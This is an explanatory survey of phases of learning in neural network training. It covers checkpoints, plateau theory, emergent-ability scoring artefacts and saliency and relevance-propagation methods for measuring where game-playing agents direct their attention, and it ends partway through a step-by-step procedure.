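# Phases of learning inside neural networks: what internal representations and attention show during training

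## Training runs, checkpoints and the two meanings of attention

A phase of learning is a stretch of a neural network's training in which some measure of the network's internal workings stays roughly level or moves steadily in one direction. Shorter transitions separate the phases. Researchers have looked for phases in programs that play video games, in language models, and in small networks built for the purpose. Most research on the insides of neural networks starts with networks that have already been trained. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares that work to the anatomy of a mature organism and the study of training to embryology, because researchers who study training examine how a network's mechanisms form, compete and replace one another.

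### Weights, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums (a common one turns every negative sum into zero). The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) studies Atari-playing networks with three convolutional layers, which slide small pattern-matching filters across the screen image, followed by a layer of 512 units and an output layer.

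Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The program then works out the gradient of the loss, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

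$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights together, *t* counts the updates (or steps), *L* is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small number. Practical versions rescale the update, but training still repeats this one operation thousands or millions of times. Phases are surprising because the updates are small and follow the same rule throughout, yet the structure they build sometimes reorganises within a short span. The loss curve, a plot of loss against steps, typically drops fast at first and then slowly.

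To study how a network changes during training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved at different steps. Much of the work on language models uses Pythia, a family of English-language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. *Pythia* (2023) released intermediate checkpoints and kept the order of the training text the same for every model, so researchers can link any checkpoint to the exact text the model had processed by then. Each run lasts 143,000 steps, with about two million tokens per step, and produces 154 checkpoints. One is saved before the first update, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest at every thousandth step.

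The spacing between checkpoints limits what anyone can claim about timing. Late in a Pythia run, a change that took nine steps can look identical to one that took nine hundred, since both may fall between two saved copies. Many studies also use only some of the available checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which follows how Pythia models learn to handle words with more than one sense, used all 154 checkpoints for the 14-million-weight model but only 20 for the 410-million-weight model.

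A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It fixes the network's initial weights and the order of its training data, so a new seed gives a new run of the same experiment. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine further runs for each of five Pythia sizes, for a total of ten seeds per size. Within a size, test accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two odd runs among the largest models. The researchers also compared each run's answers on two sets of science questions with those of the original run of the same size, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. Runs with nearly the same accuracy can therefore give different answers to many questions, and a pattern found in one run may be specific to that run. Each new seed changed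 both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Agents that produce their own training data

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it, the agent receives an observation from its environment at each time step, chooses an action and then receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It usually assigns a probability to each available action.

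Pong, the old table-tennis video game, makes a convenient example. The observation in Beylier and colleagues' experiments is a stack of four successive screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in shades of grey. A single image would not do, because a still picture of a ball gives no clue to where the ball is heading. The actions move a paddle up or down. The reward is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and zero the rest of the time. Training aims to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards to come with later ones counting for less:

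$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With the discount γ at 0.99, a common setting, a point the agent will win a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to learn from rewards that may arrive long after the actions that produced them.

A language model's training text is collected before training begins, but a game-playing agent generates its data by playing, so the data change whenever its policy changes. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) gives a simple example. If moving left currently looks best, most of the training samples will come from the left-hand side. If an update then makes moving right look best, most will come from the right. This feedback loop can trap the agent in a poor policy or make learning break down altogether.

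Phases are harder to interpret in agents than in language models because an agent's behavior affects the data it learns from. For example, an agent that has just learned to return the ball starts to see long rallies, which were rare in its earlier data. If its hidden layers change at about the same time, the change may have improved its play, or it may have resulted from the new data that better play produced.

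The loss curve is also much less useful here. Some algorithms use the network's own earlier weights to compute part of the target in the loss, so the target changes during training and a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better play. Researchers therefore mostly plot the score, which is the average reward per game.

Three algorithms for training agents come up again and again:

- DQN (deep Q-network), which Mnih and colleagues introduced, trains a network to predict the return that would follow each possible action, and mostly plays the action with the highest prediction.
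- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy, the actor, beside a predictor of returns, the critic, and makes an action more probable when it turned out better than the critic's prediction.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, also has an actor and a critic but makes several passes over each batch of play, with a limit that removes the incentive to push an action's probability far from its old value (beyond 20% either way, in a typical setting).

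DQN stores past moments of play in a replay buffer and draws random samples from it for each update. Each entry holds an observation, the agent's action, the reward that followed and the next observation. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames. Because those frames come from many older versions of the policy, the buffer smooths out the swings between left and right. It also allows one rare event to be used in many updates.

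A2C and PPO have no replay buffer. They learn from new play and then discard it, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, classes as on-policy learning. DQN is off-policy because its data may come from a policy other than the current one. A2C's method comes from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which stabilized training by running many copies of the agent in parallel instead of using a buffer. So two agents with the same hidden layers, playing the same game, may be training on quite different screens at a given moment. Murphy also warns that results in reinforcement learning can vary so much between runs that it is hard to draw valid conclusions. Beylier and colleagues accordingly trained ten agents, each with its own seed, for each combination of game and algorithm in their Atari experiments.

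### Representations

When an input passes through a network, every hidden unit takes on some value. The list of those values is the network's representation of that input. In the Pong agents above, the last hidden layer represents each stack of four screens as 512 numbers, which are the output layer's only input.

The list is a point in a space with 512 dimensions, and screens whose points are close together lead to similar outputs. Early in training, a screen with the ball near the top and a screen with the ball near the bottom might have almost the same point, so the agent could hardly respond to them differently. If the points are far apart at later checkpoints, the network has begun to represent the ball's height, whether or not it moves the paddle any better yet.

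Representations change with the input as well as with the weights, so a fair comparison feeds the same inputs to every checkpoint. Single units seldom have a meaning that a person can name, so researchers often train a probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen property from the values of all the units together. Van der Wal and colleagues did this at successive Pythia checkpoints for properties such as a word's part of speech. A successful probe is evidence that the representation contains the information, but, as Kendiukhov points out, it does not prove that the network uses it.

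### Attention to the input, and attention heads

"Attention" has two technical meanings in this research, and they have little in common beyond the word.

Input attention is how much of a network's output a researcher can trace back to a given part of the input. For example, a Pong agent might assign a probability of 0.90 to moving up on a certain screen. Blurring the ball might lower that probability to 0.55, while blurring the displayed score might lower it only to 0.89. The ball's pixels would then affect the action much more than the score's pixels, so the agent's input attention on that screen would be mostly on the ball. Blurring is one of several saliency methods, which score each pixel by its influence on the output. Researchers apply these methods from outside the network, so they work even on networks without an attention mechanism, such as the convolutional Atari agents of Beylier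 and colleagues.

An attention head, by contrast, is a component of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. In the sentence "The fisherman sat down on the bank", the word "bank" could mean a riverside or a place that lends money. A head at that position might put a weight of 0.7 on "fisherman" and spread the other 0.3 over the remaining words, bringing information about fishing into the representation of "bank".

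The weights come from a comparison. From the representation at the current position *i*, the head computes a list of numbers called a query, and from the representation at each position *j* up to and including *i* it computes a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *d* is the length of the lists. The weights at each position add up to one. The head then takes a third list, the value, from every position, mixes these lists in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the representation at position *i*. All of this happens inside the model each time it runs, so nobody has to estimate the weights afterwards. *Start Making Sense(s)* deals with attention of this sort.

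A large weight in a head does not prove large input attention. Except in the first layer, a head reads from representations that already mix information from several words, and later layers may make little use of what it copied. A transformer also has many heads, which can read from different places at once. A report that a network "attends to" something could therefore be a claim about the influence of some pixels or about where one component reads from, and evidence for one claim does not establish the other.

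### Equal scores on different grounds

Scores are not enough even for someone who only wants good players, because agents with indistinguishable scores can perform very differently against a new opponent. Suppose two imaginary Pong agents both win by 21 points to 2 on average, but the first agent's actions depend on the ball and the second's depend on the opponent's paddle. The second agent's method works because the computer opponent in this version of the game always keeps its paddle level with the ball, so the paddle's position shows the ball's height. If that opponent were replaced with one that waits in the middle of its side until the last moment, the first agent would keep winning and the second would lose nearly every point.

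The two agents could also be one agent at two checkpoints. If it relied on the paddle at the earlier checkpoint and on the ball at the later one, but scored the same at both, its score curve would be flat even though the way it played had changed completely.

A loss curve can also hide sudden changes, because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose a language model suddenly gets better at predicting one kind of token, such as names that have already appeared in the text, and that these make up 2% of all tokens. If the loss on them falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the overall loss falls by only 0.03, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations.

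Curves can also mislead in the other direction, by jumping when nothing inside the agent has changed abruptly. An agent whose paddle misses the ball by a little less each week of training scores nothing until the paddle reaches the ball, and then its score jumps.

A claim that networks learn in phases must rest on measurements from inside the network, and it raises three questions. How does one measure a phase, and how large and lasting must a change be to mark its end? Does the same sequence of phases recur with another seed, another game or a larger model? Does the internal change come before the change in behaviour, cause it, or merely accompany it?

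## What counts as a phase of learning

Researchers use "phase" to mean three different things: a flat stretch in a curve, a span of training named after what the network is learning, or a phase in the physics sense, such as ice or liquid water. Strong evidence for a phase in one sense may not be evidence for a phase in another.

### Plateaus, contents and physical phases

The weakest claim is that a curve has a plateau, meaning that some quantity, usually the loss or a score, hardly changes for a long time and changes a lot shortly before or after. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) describes such curves as a recurring observation, with drops that take much less time than the flat stretches between them. To establish a plateau, a researcher needs enough checkpoints to compare the rate of change inside and outside the flat stretch, and an estimate of how much the curve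 varies from noise alone.

Other phases are named for what happens inside the network. Kendiukhov describes an example from research on how language models store new facts. The set of components that handles a fact, called a circuit, at first gains and loses members quickly (the formation phase). Later the membership settles, and training mostly adjusts the weights inside the circuit (the optimisation phase). Justifying those names requires measuring which components belong to the circuit and how fast that membership changes, because a loss curve shows neither. Similarly, claiming that a Pong agent goes through a "ball phase" requires comparable measures of input attention to the ball, the paddles and the score, and the ball's measure has to be the one that changes. One such phase can follow another while the loss falls steadily, without a plateau.

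Physicists define a phase much more strictly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) presents a theory of how attention heads that copy tokens form. It defines a phase as a large-scale regime whose behaviour stays qualitatively the same, and a control parameter as a quantity whose change can move the system from one regime to another, as temperature does for water. A true phase transition exists only in the limit of infinite system size. In a finite system, measurable quantities normally vary smoothly, even if steeply.

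One network of one size is therefore not enough to establish a transition of this kind. The usual test, finite-size scaling, repeats the experiment at several sizes and checks whether the boundary sharpens. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) applies this test to Hopfield networks, which store patterns and complete them from damaged versions. Recall fails once a network holds too many patterns for its number of units. In the paper's simulations, the drop from good to bad recall became steeper as the networks grew, and the peak in a measure of fluctuations near the critical load rose roughly as a power of network size. If recall had worsened only gradually, the slope would have levelled off at a finite value.

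Similar tests exist for other control parameters. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) varies the size of the update step and plots the Binder cumulant, a statistic that compares the tails of a distribution with its spread. The curves for different network sizes cross at a single step size, which marks the critical point. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) adds noise and reports that the range over which accuracy changes narrows as the number of units grows.

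None of these three control parameters is training time, so the results don't apply to learning curves. Finite-size tests of events during training are much rarer, although *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) attempts one for grokking, a delayed jump from memorising examples to generalising.

Many authors use the term "phase transition" from physics without testing whether the change gets sharper as the system grows. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) applied it to jumps in performance between smaller and larger models, meaning a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from the smaller ones. This definition depends on whether the change was foreseeable, so it could fit a curve whose steepest part would look the same in a system a thousand times larger.

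### How smooth updates produce plateaus

A network's performance can plateau and then suddenly improve without training ever having been stuck. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed this in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* by solving the training equations of a network with an input layer, one hidden layer, an output layer and no nonlinear functions. Such a network can only multiply its input by a matrix, which a network without a hidden layer could also do. But the hidden layer changes how the network learns, because the output depends on the product of two sets of weights.

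The training examples define a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, splits this table into independent patterns called modes. Each mode pairs one combination of inputs with one combination of outputs, and its strength *s* measures how strongly the data link the two. In a data set about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, while a weak one might separate robins from sparrows.

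For a single mode, let *w*₁ be the weight from the input to the hidden layer and *w*₂ the weight from there to the output. The network has learned the mode when the product *a* = *w*₁*w*₂ equals *s*. Gradient descent on the squared error, with very small steps, gives

$$\tau \frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2\,(s - w_1 w_2), \qquad \tau \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1\,(s - w_1 w_2)$$

where *t* counts updates and τ is one divided by the learning rate. The speed of each weight is proportional to the size of the other one. If both are tiny, both grow slowly, however large the error is. When the two weights start out equal, the equations reduce to one for their product:

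$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

Early on, *s* − *a* is practically constant and *a* grows exponentially. Doubling a tiny number leaves a tiny number, so for a long time the growth is invisible in the loss. Then *a* reaches a noticeable size, rises fast and levels off as it approaches *s*. Starting from *a*₀, the whole course is

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,E}{E - 1 + s/a_0}, \qquad E = e^{2st/\tau}$$

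and the mode reaches half its strength at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

The network learns strong modes first because *s* is in the denominator. With *a*₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 reaches its halfway point at about 1.33τ and a mode of strength 1 at about 3.45τ. If the second mode has strength 2.5 instead, it reaches its halfway point at 1.56τ, soon after the first. The table shows both pairs. The error is the sum of the squared differences between each mode's strength and the strength the network has learned.

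| Time (in units of τ) | Learned of mode 3 | Learned of mode 1 | Error, modes 3 and 1 | Error, modes 3 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 9.9 | 15.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 8.0 | 12.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 2.5 | 3.00 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 3.5 | 3.00 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
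| 4.0 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

When the modes have strengths 3 and 1, the error falls by 6.4 between 1.0τ and 1.5τ but by only 0.14 between 2.0τ and 2.5τ, and then falls faster again. When the strengths are 3 and 2.5, the error has one long fall with no plateau between the modes. The content phases are still present in this case, because the stronger mode stays ahead of the weaker one throughout, and measuring the modes separately would show this.

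Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau. At *a*₀ = 0.000001, modes of strength 3 and 1 reach their halfway points at 2.49τ and 6.91τ, but their rises take no longer than before. A researcher can therefore make a plateau several times longer without changing the data or the architecture.

Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and that the starting weights are chosen so that the modes don't interfere. They then tried less artificial cases, simulating linear networks from small random weights, and also networks with a nonlinear function in the hidden layer, on 32 inputs whose features came from a branching tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both, though learning was somewhat delayed where modes competed. They warned that the good match with the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

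In this example, one equation governs the whole run, with no barrier to cross and no new mechanism that switches on at the end of a plateau. A plateau and a sharp drop are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a barrier or a new mechanism.

### Gradual rank increase in transformers

Transformers are very different from linear networks, but each attention head also multiplies trained matrices together. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) showed that this multiplication is enough to produce learning in stages, at least in a simplified transformer. In their model, the rank of a head's weight products (the number of independent directions each can act along) rises by at most one per stage.

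The mechanism is close to that of the linear network. All trained weights start at a small size α and enter the output only as products of pairs. While they are tiny, each grows or shrinks exponentially at its own rate, and the loss stays flat. One pair reaches a noticeable size before the rest. The loss then drops quickly, the weights settle near a new resting point, and the remaining pairs continue their exponential growth from the size they had reached. The length of the plateau is proportional to log(1/α), while the drop does not take longer as α shrinks. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the plateaus twice as long and leaves the length of the drops about the same.

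As α, the scale of the starting weights, approaches zero, the loss curve becomes a staircase when time is measured in units of log(1/α). The boundaries between phases sharpen in a limit, as the physicist's sense of a phase requires, but the network stays the same size throughout. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that large transformers have sharper phases than small ones.

The proof needs several assumptions:

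- The matrices in each head are diagonal (all their entries off the main diagonal are zero), and training changes only the attention weights.
- Updates are infinitely small, and the network contains no function with a sharp corner. This excludes the common one that sets negative sums to zero.
- No two pairs become large at the same moment.
- Each resting point is a true local minimum for the weights already in use, and small disturbances don't change where a stage ends up.

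The requirement of a true local minimum cannot be met when the loss keeps pushing the weights to grow forever. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, can do this. Boix-Adserà and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that adding a penalty on large weights might solve it.

They also trained ordinary transformers without these restrictions, on images and on text, with a standard optimiser and cross-entropy loss. To exclude the random starting weights, they subtracted the initial weight products from the current ones and measured the stable rank of the difference. Stable rank is a smooth stand-in for rank that sums the squares of a matrix's singular values and divides by the largest square. The stable rank of this difference rose gradually during training and ended low compared with the rank of the starting matrices. In a six-layer image model, the staged pattern was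 visible at every starting scale they tried and clearest at the smallest.

These experiments support the idea that transformers add directions a few at a time, but they are weaker evidence for plateaus. The curves for the ordinary models are averages over all the heads in a layer, and such an average would rise smoothly if many heads had plateaus and jumps at different times, or if they had no plateaus.

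### Jumps that come from the scoring

Suppose a language model has to give a ten-token answer, and the test counts the answer as correct only if every token is right. If each token is independently right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
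| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

The second improvement in per-token accuracy is smaller than the first (0.08 against 0.10), but it raises the test score by more (0.47 against 0.24). Earlier in training, at a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 200 questions.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scoring of this kind explains most of the sudden abilities that others had reported in larger models. They tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they scored only exact answers as correct, accuracy showed the familiar jump with model size on answers of four or five digits. The same outputs improved smoothly with size when scored by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the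 small models gave exact answers more often than chance, so they had seemed incapable partly because the test was too small.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. In a hand-labelled list of claimed emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice metric that gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. When they rescored one model family with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also produced artificial "emergent abilities" in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

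Their analysis compares models of different sizes and assumes that errors are independent, which they concede is false for real text. Neither limitation weakens the argument much when it is applied to scores plotted against training steps. The arithmetic doesn't depend on what makes *p* rise, and a milder version of the distortion remains when errors cluster. A sharp rise in an all-or-nothing score during training is therefore compatible with steady improvement in *p*.

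Not every jump is necessarily an artefact of scoring, as several replies have pointed out. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams and scored them by accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three stayed poor until the pre-training loss fell below a certain value, then improved. The Brier score changes smoothly with the predicted probabilities, so scoring alone cannot explain this turn. However, plotting the results against loss may have contributed. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so the plot squeezes many thousands of late steps into a narrow strip, where a slow improvement can look steep.

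Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a different reply in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with hundreds of seeds. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, apart from a sudden onset at a minimum size. A researcher with one run per size could still see an abrupt jump if one run came from the failing cluster and the run at the next size came from the successful one.

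The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous error, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. They found the same split in a language model of half a billion weights. They made 80 copies of it, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer in each, and trained the copies on news text with 10% exam questions mixed in. Some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and some did not, and a statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that their losses formed a single cluster (*p* < 0.001). The team partly reset one model to save compute instead of doing 80 independent runs, so the result may not hold for training from scratch. Still, the difference between models that learned and models that did not seems real in these cases, rather than a product of the chosen metric.

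*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that, besides the smoothness of a metric, it matters what score counts as mastering the task. For example, a calculator that gets nine digits out of ten right is useless for many purposes. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

For phases during training, the two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a jump appearing only in a thresholded score may be an artifact of the metric. The replies give reasons to think a jump is real if it also appears in per-token probabilities within a single training run.

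### Axes, checkpoints and schedules

Plots of training often use a logarithmic time axis, on which steps 10 and 100 are as far apart as steps 10,000 and 100,000. A measure that follows 1 − exp(−*t*/1000) closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to its final value at every step, so it changes fastest at the first step and slows down from then on. Its values at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 0.001, 0.01, 0.10, 0.63 and 1.00. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve has a long flat start, a steep rise around step 1,000 and a flat end, which a reader would take for two phases and a transition.

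Linear axes have the opposite problem. In a Pythia run, the checkpoints up to step 512 take up less than 0.4% of a linear axis of 143,000 steps, so an early transition would be invisible. Stretching the time axis can create or remove a plateau, but it cannot change which of two measures reaches its halfway point first, so claims about order are safer than claims about suddenness.

Widely spaced measurements make it harder to tell whether a change was sudden. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a well-known case in which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights scored 1%, 8% and 80% on a benchmark. The score rose by one percentage point per billion weights between the two smaller models and by less than half a point per billion after that. Improvement therefore slowed per added weight, but it sped up per doubling of size, from about 6 points to about 19. With no models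 between 13 and 175 billion weights, the data can't show whether the rise was sudden. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the related point that a few widely spaced samples from a smooth curve such as *x*ⁿ can look like a jump.

Most Pythia checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, which limits claims about timing in the same way. When two measures change between one checkpoint and the next, nobody can tell which changed first.

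Changes in the learning rate can also create false phases, and published plots of loss against steps seldom correct for them. Most large runs raise the rate at the start and lower it later. In the equations of Saxe and colleagues, the learning rate enters only through τ, so a tenfold cut makes learning ten times slower. The mode of strength 1 in the table above goes from 0.29 to 0.75 between 3τ and 4τ. If the rate fell to a tenth at 3τ, the same progress would take ten times as many updates, and the curve would bend towards a plateau unrelated to the data. Raising the rate again would then speed up progress, which would look like a breakthrough.

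One remedy is to plot the measure against the running total of the learning rate instead of the step count. The correction is exact only for plain gradient descent with tiny steps, because common optimisers rescale updates and larger steps add noise. A second run with a constant learning rate is a better check when there is enough compute for it.

Even with a good curve, someone has to decide where a phase ends, because a smooth rise has no clear start or end. The same two curves can show a plateau or not, depending on the cutoffs chosen. If a transition runs from 10% to 90% of a mode's final strength, the mode of strength 3 finishes at 1.70τ and the mode of strength 1 starts at 2.35τ, leaving a plateau of about 0.65τ. If it runs from 1% to 99%, the first transition ends at 2.10τ but the second starts at 1.16τ, so they overlap and there is no plateau.

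Drawing phase boundaries by eye hides the rule used to place them, and it lets a researcher put a boundary where some other measure happens to change. An algorithm that fits straight segments to the curve is more consistent, but it will find a breakpoint even in a smooth curve. Researchers would avoid most of these problems by fixing a rule before looking at the results and checking that a different reasonable rule gives similar phases.

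### A claimed transition in a small transformer

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, aimed to avoid both the logarithmic axis and the thresholded score. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict the next character in about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, and repeated the training with five seeds. Each run lasted 600 epochs, which they also call steps. At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 characters. They split this text into words and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

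They then divided the words into windows of 21 and counted the correct ones in each window. If correct words turned up rarely and independently, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, and the ratio of their variance to their mean, called the index of dispersion *D*, would be 1. A value below 1 means that the counts are more even than a Poisson distribution predicts. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the counts match a Poisson distribution exactly and grows with any mismatch.

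On a linear time axis, both measures had what Hong and Hong call a cusp at epochs 230 to 250. For correct words, *D* fell from near 1 to below 1, with a brief return towards 1 in that window. For incorrect words, *D* moved in the opposite direction. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then collapsed. The loss curve was smooth throughout. They concluded that the network reorganises abruptly, in a way similar to a phase transition, and that the agreement between many measures rules out an artefact.

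The measures are less independent than that argument needs. Every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, and a window always holds 21 words. If each word is correct with probability *q*, independently of the rest, the count of correct words is binomial, and its mean and variance are

$$\mu = 21q, \qquad \sigma^2 = 21q(1-q), \qquad D = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} = 1 - q$$

As *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, *D* falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect words. A growing share of correct words is therefore enough to produce the reported swap. The KL divergence from a Poisson distribution would shift in the same directions. A short dip in the share of correct words would also briefly push *D* back towards 1. To find real structure in the text, one would have to compare the counts with a binomial distribution instead of a Poisson one.

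The scoring here is also all-or-nothing for each word, since a word counts as correct only when all its characters fit together. *D* and the KL divergence are continuous functions of the counts, but the counts come from a threshold. The probability that the network assigns to "you" after a space would have been a cleaner measure.

Hong and Hong also place the transition at different points in training. They mostly put it at steps 230 to 250, but they describe step 350 as coinciding precisely with the cusps, and the faster growth in correct vocabulary runs from step 250 to step 400. They tested only one model size on one data set, so there is no evidence yet about whether the change sharpens in larger networks. They leave finite-size scaling to future work and say that the link between their word statistics and the network's internal representations remains open.

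Between roughly epochs 200 and 400, a small model went from producing fragments to short words. This change appears on a linear axis, so it cannot be an artifact of a logarithmic one. The result supports a content phase in the model's output, defined by word formation, but not a phase in the physicist's sense.

### A checklist for a claimed phase

1. Does the claim concern a plateau, a content or a physical phase, and does the evidence fit that sense? For a physical phase, look for several system sizes.
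2. Which measure defines the phase, and does it come from inside the network or from its output?
3. Does the change survive a switch from all-or-nothing scoring to probabilities or loss per token?
4. Does the plateau appear on both a linear and a logarithmic time axis? If not, is the claim really about order?
5. How many checkpoints lie inside the transition?
6. Did the learning rate change near the boundary?
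7. Who or what drew the boundary, by which rule, and would another rule move it?
8. Do single runs show the change, since an average over runs can blur a jump?
9. If several measures agree, could one underlying quantity drive them all?

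## How an agent's attention to objects is measured

Saliency methods score each pixel separately. Beylier and colleagues add up the scores within each object, because a stack of four Pong screens has 28,224 pixels, and average the totals over many stacks, because one stack is a poor guide to what an agent relies on in general.

### Three ways to score a pixel

Gradient methods compute how much the network's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. They need only one backward pass through the network, but the resulting maps are usually noisy. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over copies of the input with random noise added (20 copies in Beylier and colleagues' work).

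Perturbation methods change part of the image and run the network again. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small area around one location at a time and scored it by

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2$$

where *I* is the original input, *I*′ is the input with the blur around location (*i*, *j*), and π lists the numbers from which the policy computes its action probabilities. They chose a blur because a grey square would add edges of its own. They also argued that gradients can point towards images that would never occur in the game, while a blurred ball is just a ball in a less certain position. The price is a separate run of the network for every location, so they computed one score per patch of five by five pixels. A blur also leaves a uniform area as it was, so this method can't show that an agent relies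 on a patch of screen being empty.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on down to the pixels. Beylier and colleagues use it as their main method.

### Relevance propagation step by step

The rule for dividing a unit's relevance varies. The z+ rule counts only positive contributions:

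$$z_{ij} = x_i \max(0, w_{ij}), \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_m z_{mj}}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the activity of unit *i* in the lower layer, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from *i* to unit *j* in the upper layer. *z*ᵢⱼ is the positive contribution of *i* to *j*, which is zero if the weight is negative. *R*ⱼ is the relevance that *j* has already received, and the sum over *m* covers all units that feed into *j*.

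Suppose unit *j* has a relevance of 0.6 and receives input from three units with activities of 2, 1 and 3 through weights of 0.5, 1.0 and −0.4. Their contributions (activity times weight) are 1.0, 1.0 and −1.2. The rule ignores the negative contribution and divides the 0.6 in proportion to the two positive ones, so the three units receive 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The third unit receives no relevance even though it had the largest effect on *j*. Without it, *j*'s activity would have been 2.0 instead of 0.8.

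The shares again add up to 0.6. If this holds for every unit in every layer, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original output, a property called "conservation of relevance". A researcher can then treat the ball's relevance as a fraction of that total. Conservation does not prove that the relevance was divided correctly, since splitting the output equally among all pixels would also conserve it.

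For the game-playing agents, Beylier and colleagues apply the z+ rule in every layer except the first, where a pixel's share depends on its squared weight and not on its brightness. For the arm-control agents, whose inputs can be negative, they count the positive shares twice and subtract the negative shares once, which leaves the total unchanged.

### From pixels to an attention profile

The attention profile combines two rounds of relevance propagation:

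1. For each input, propagate relevance from the output to the last hidden layer. Keep the smallest set of neurons that together carry at least 90% of the relevance.
2. For each of these neurons, set its relevance to 1 and that of all others to 0, and propagate down to the pixels. The result is a map of the pixels that drive this one neuron.
3. Add up each map over the pixels of each labelled object.
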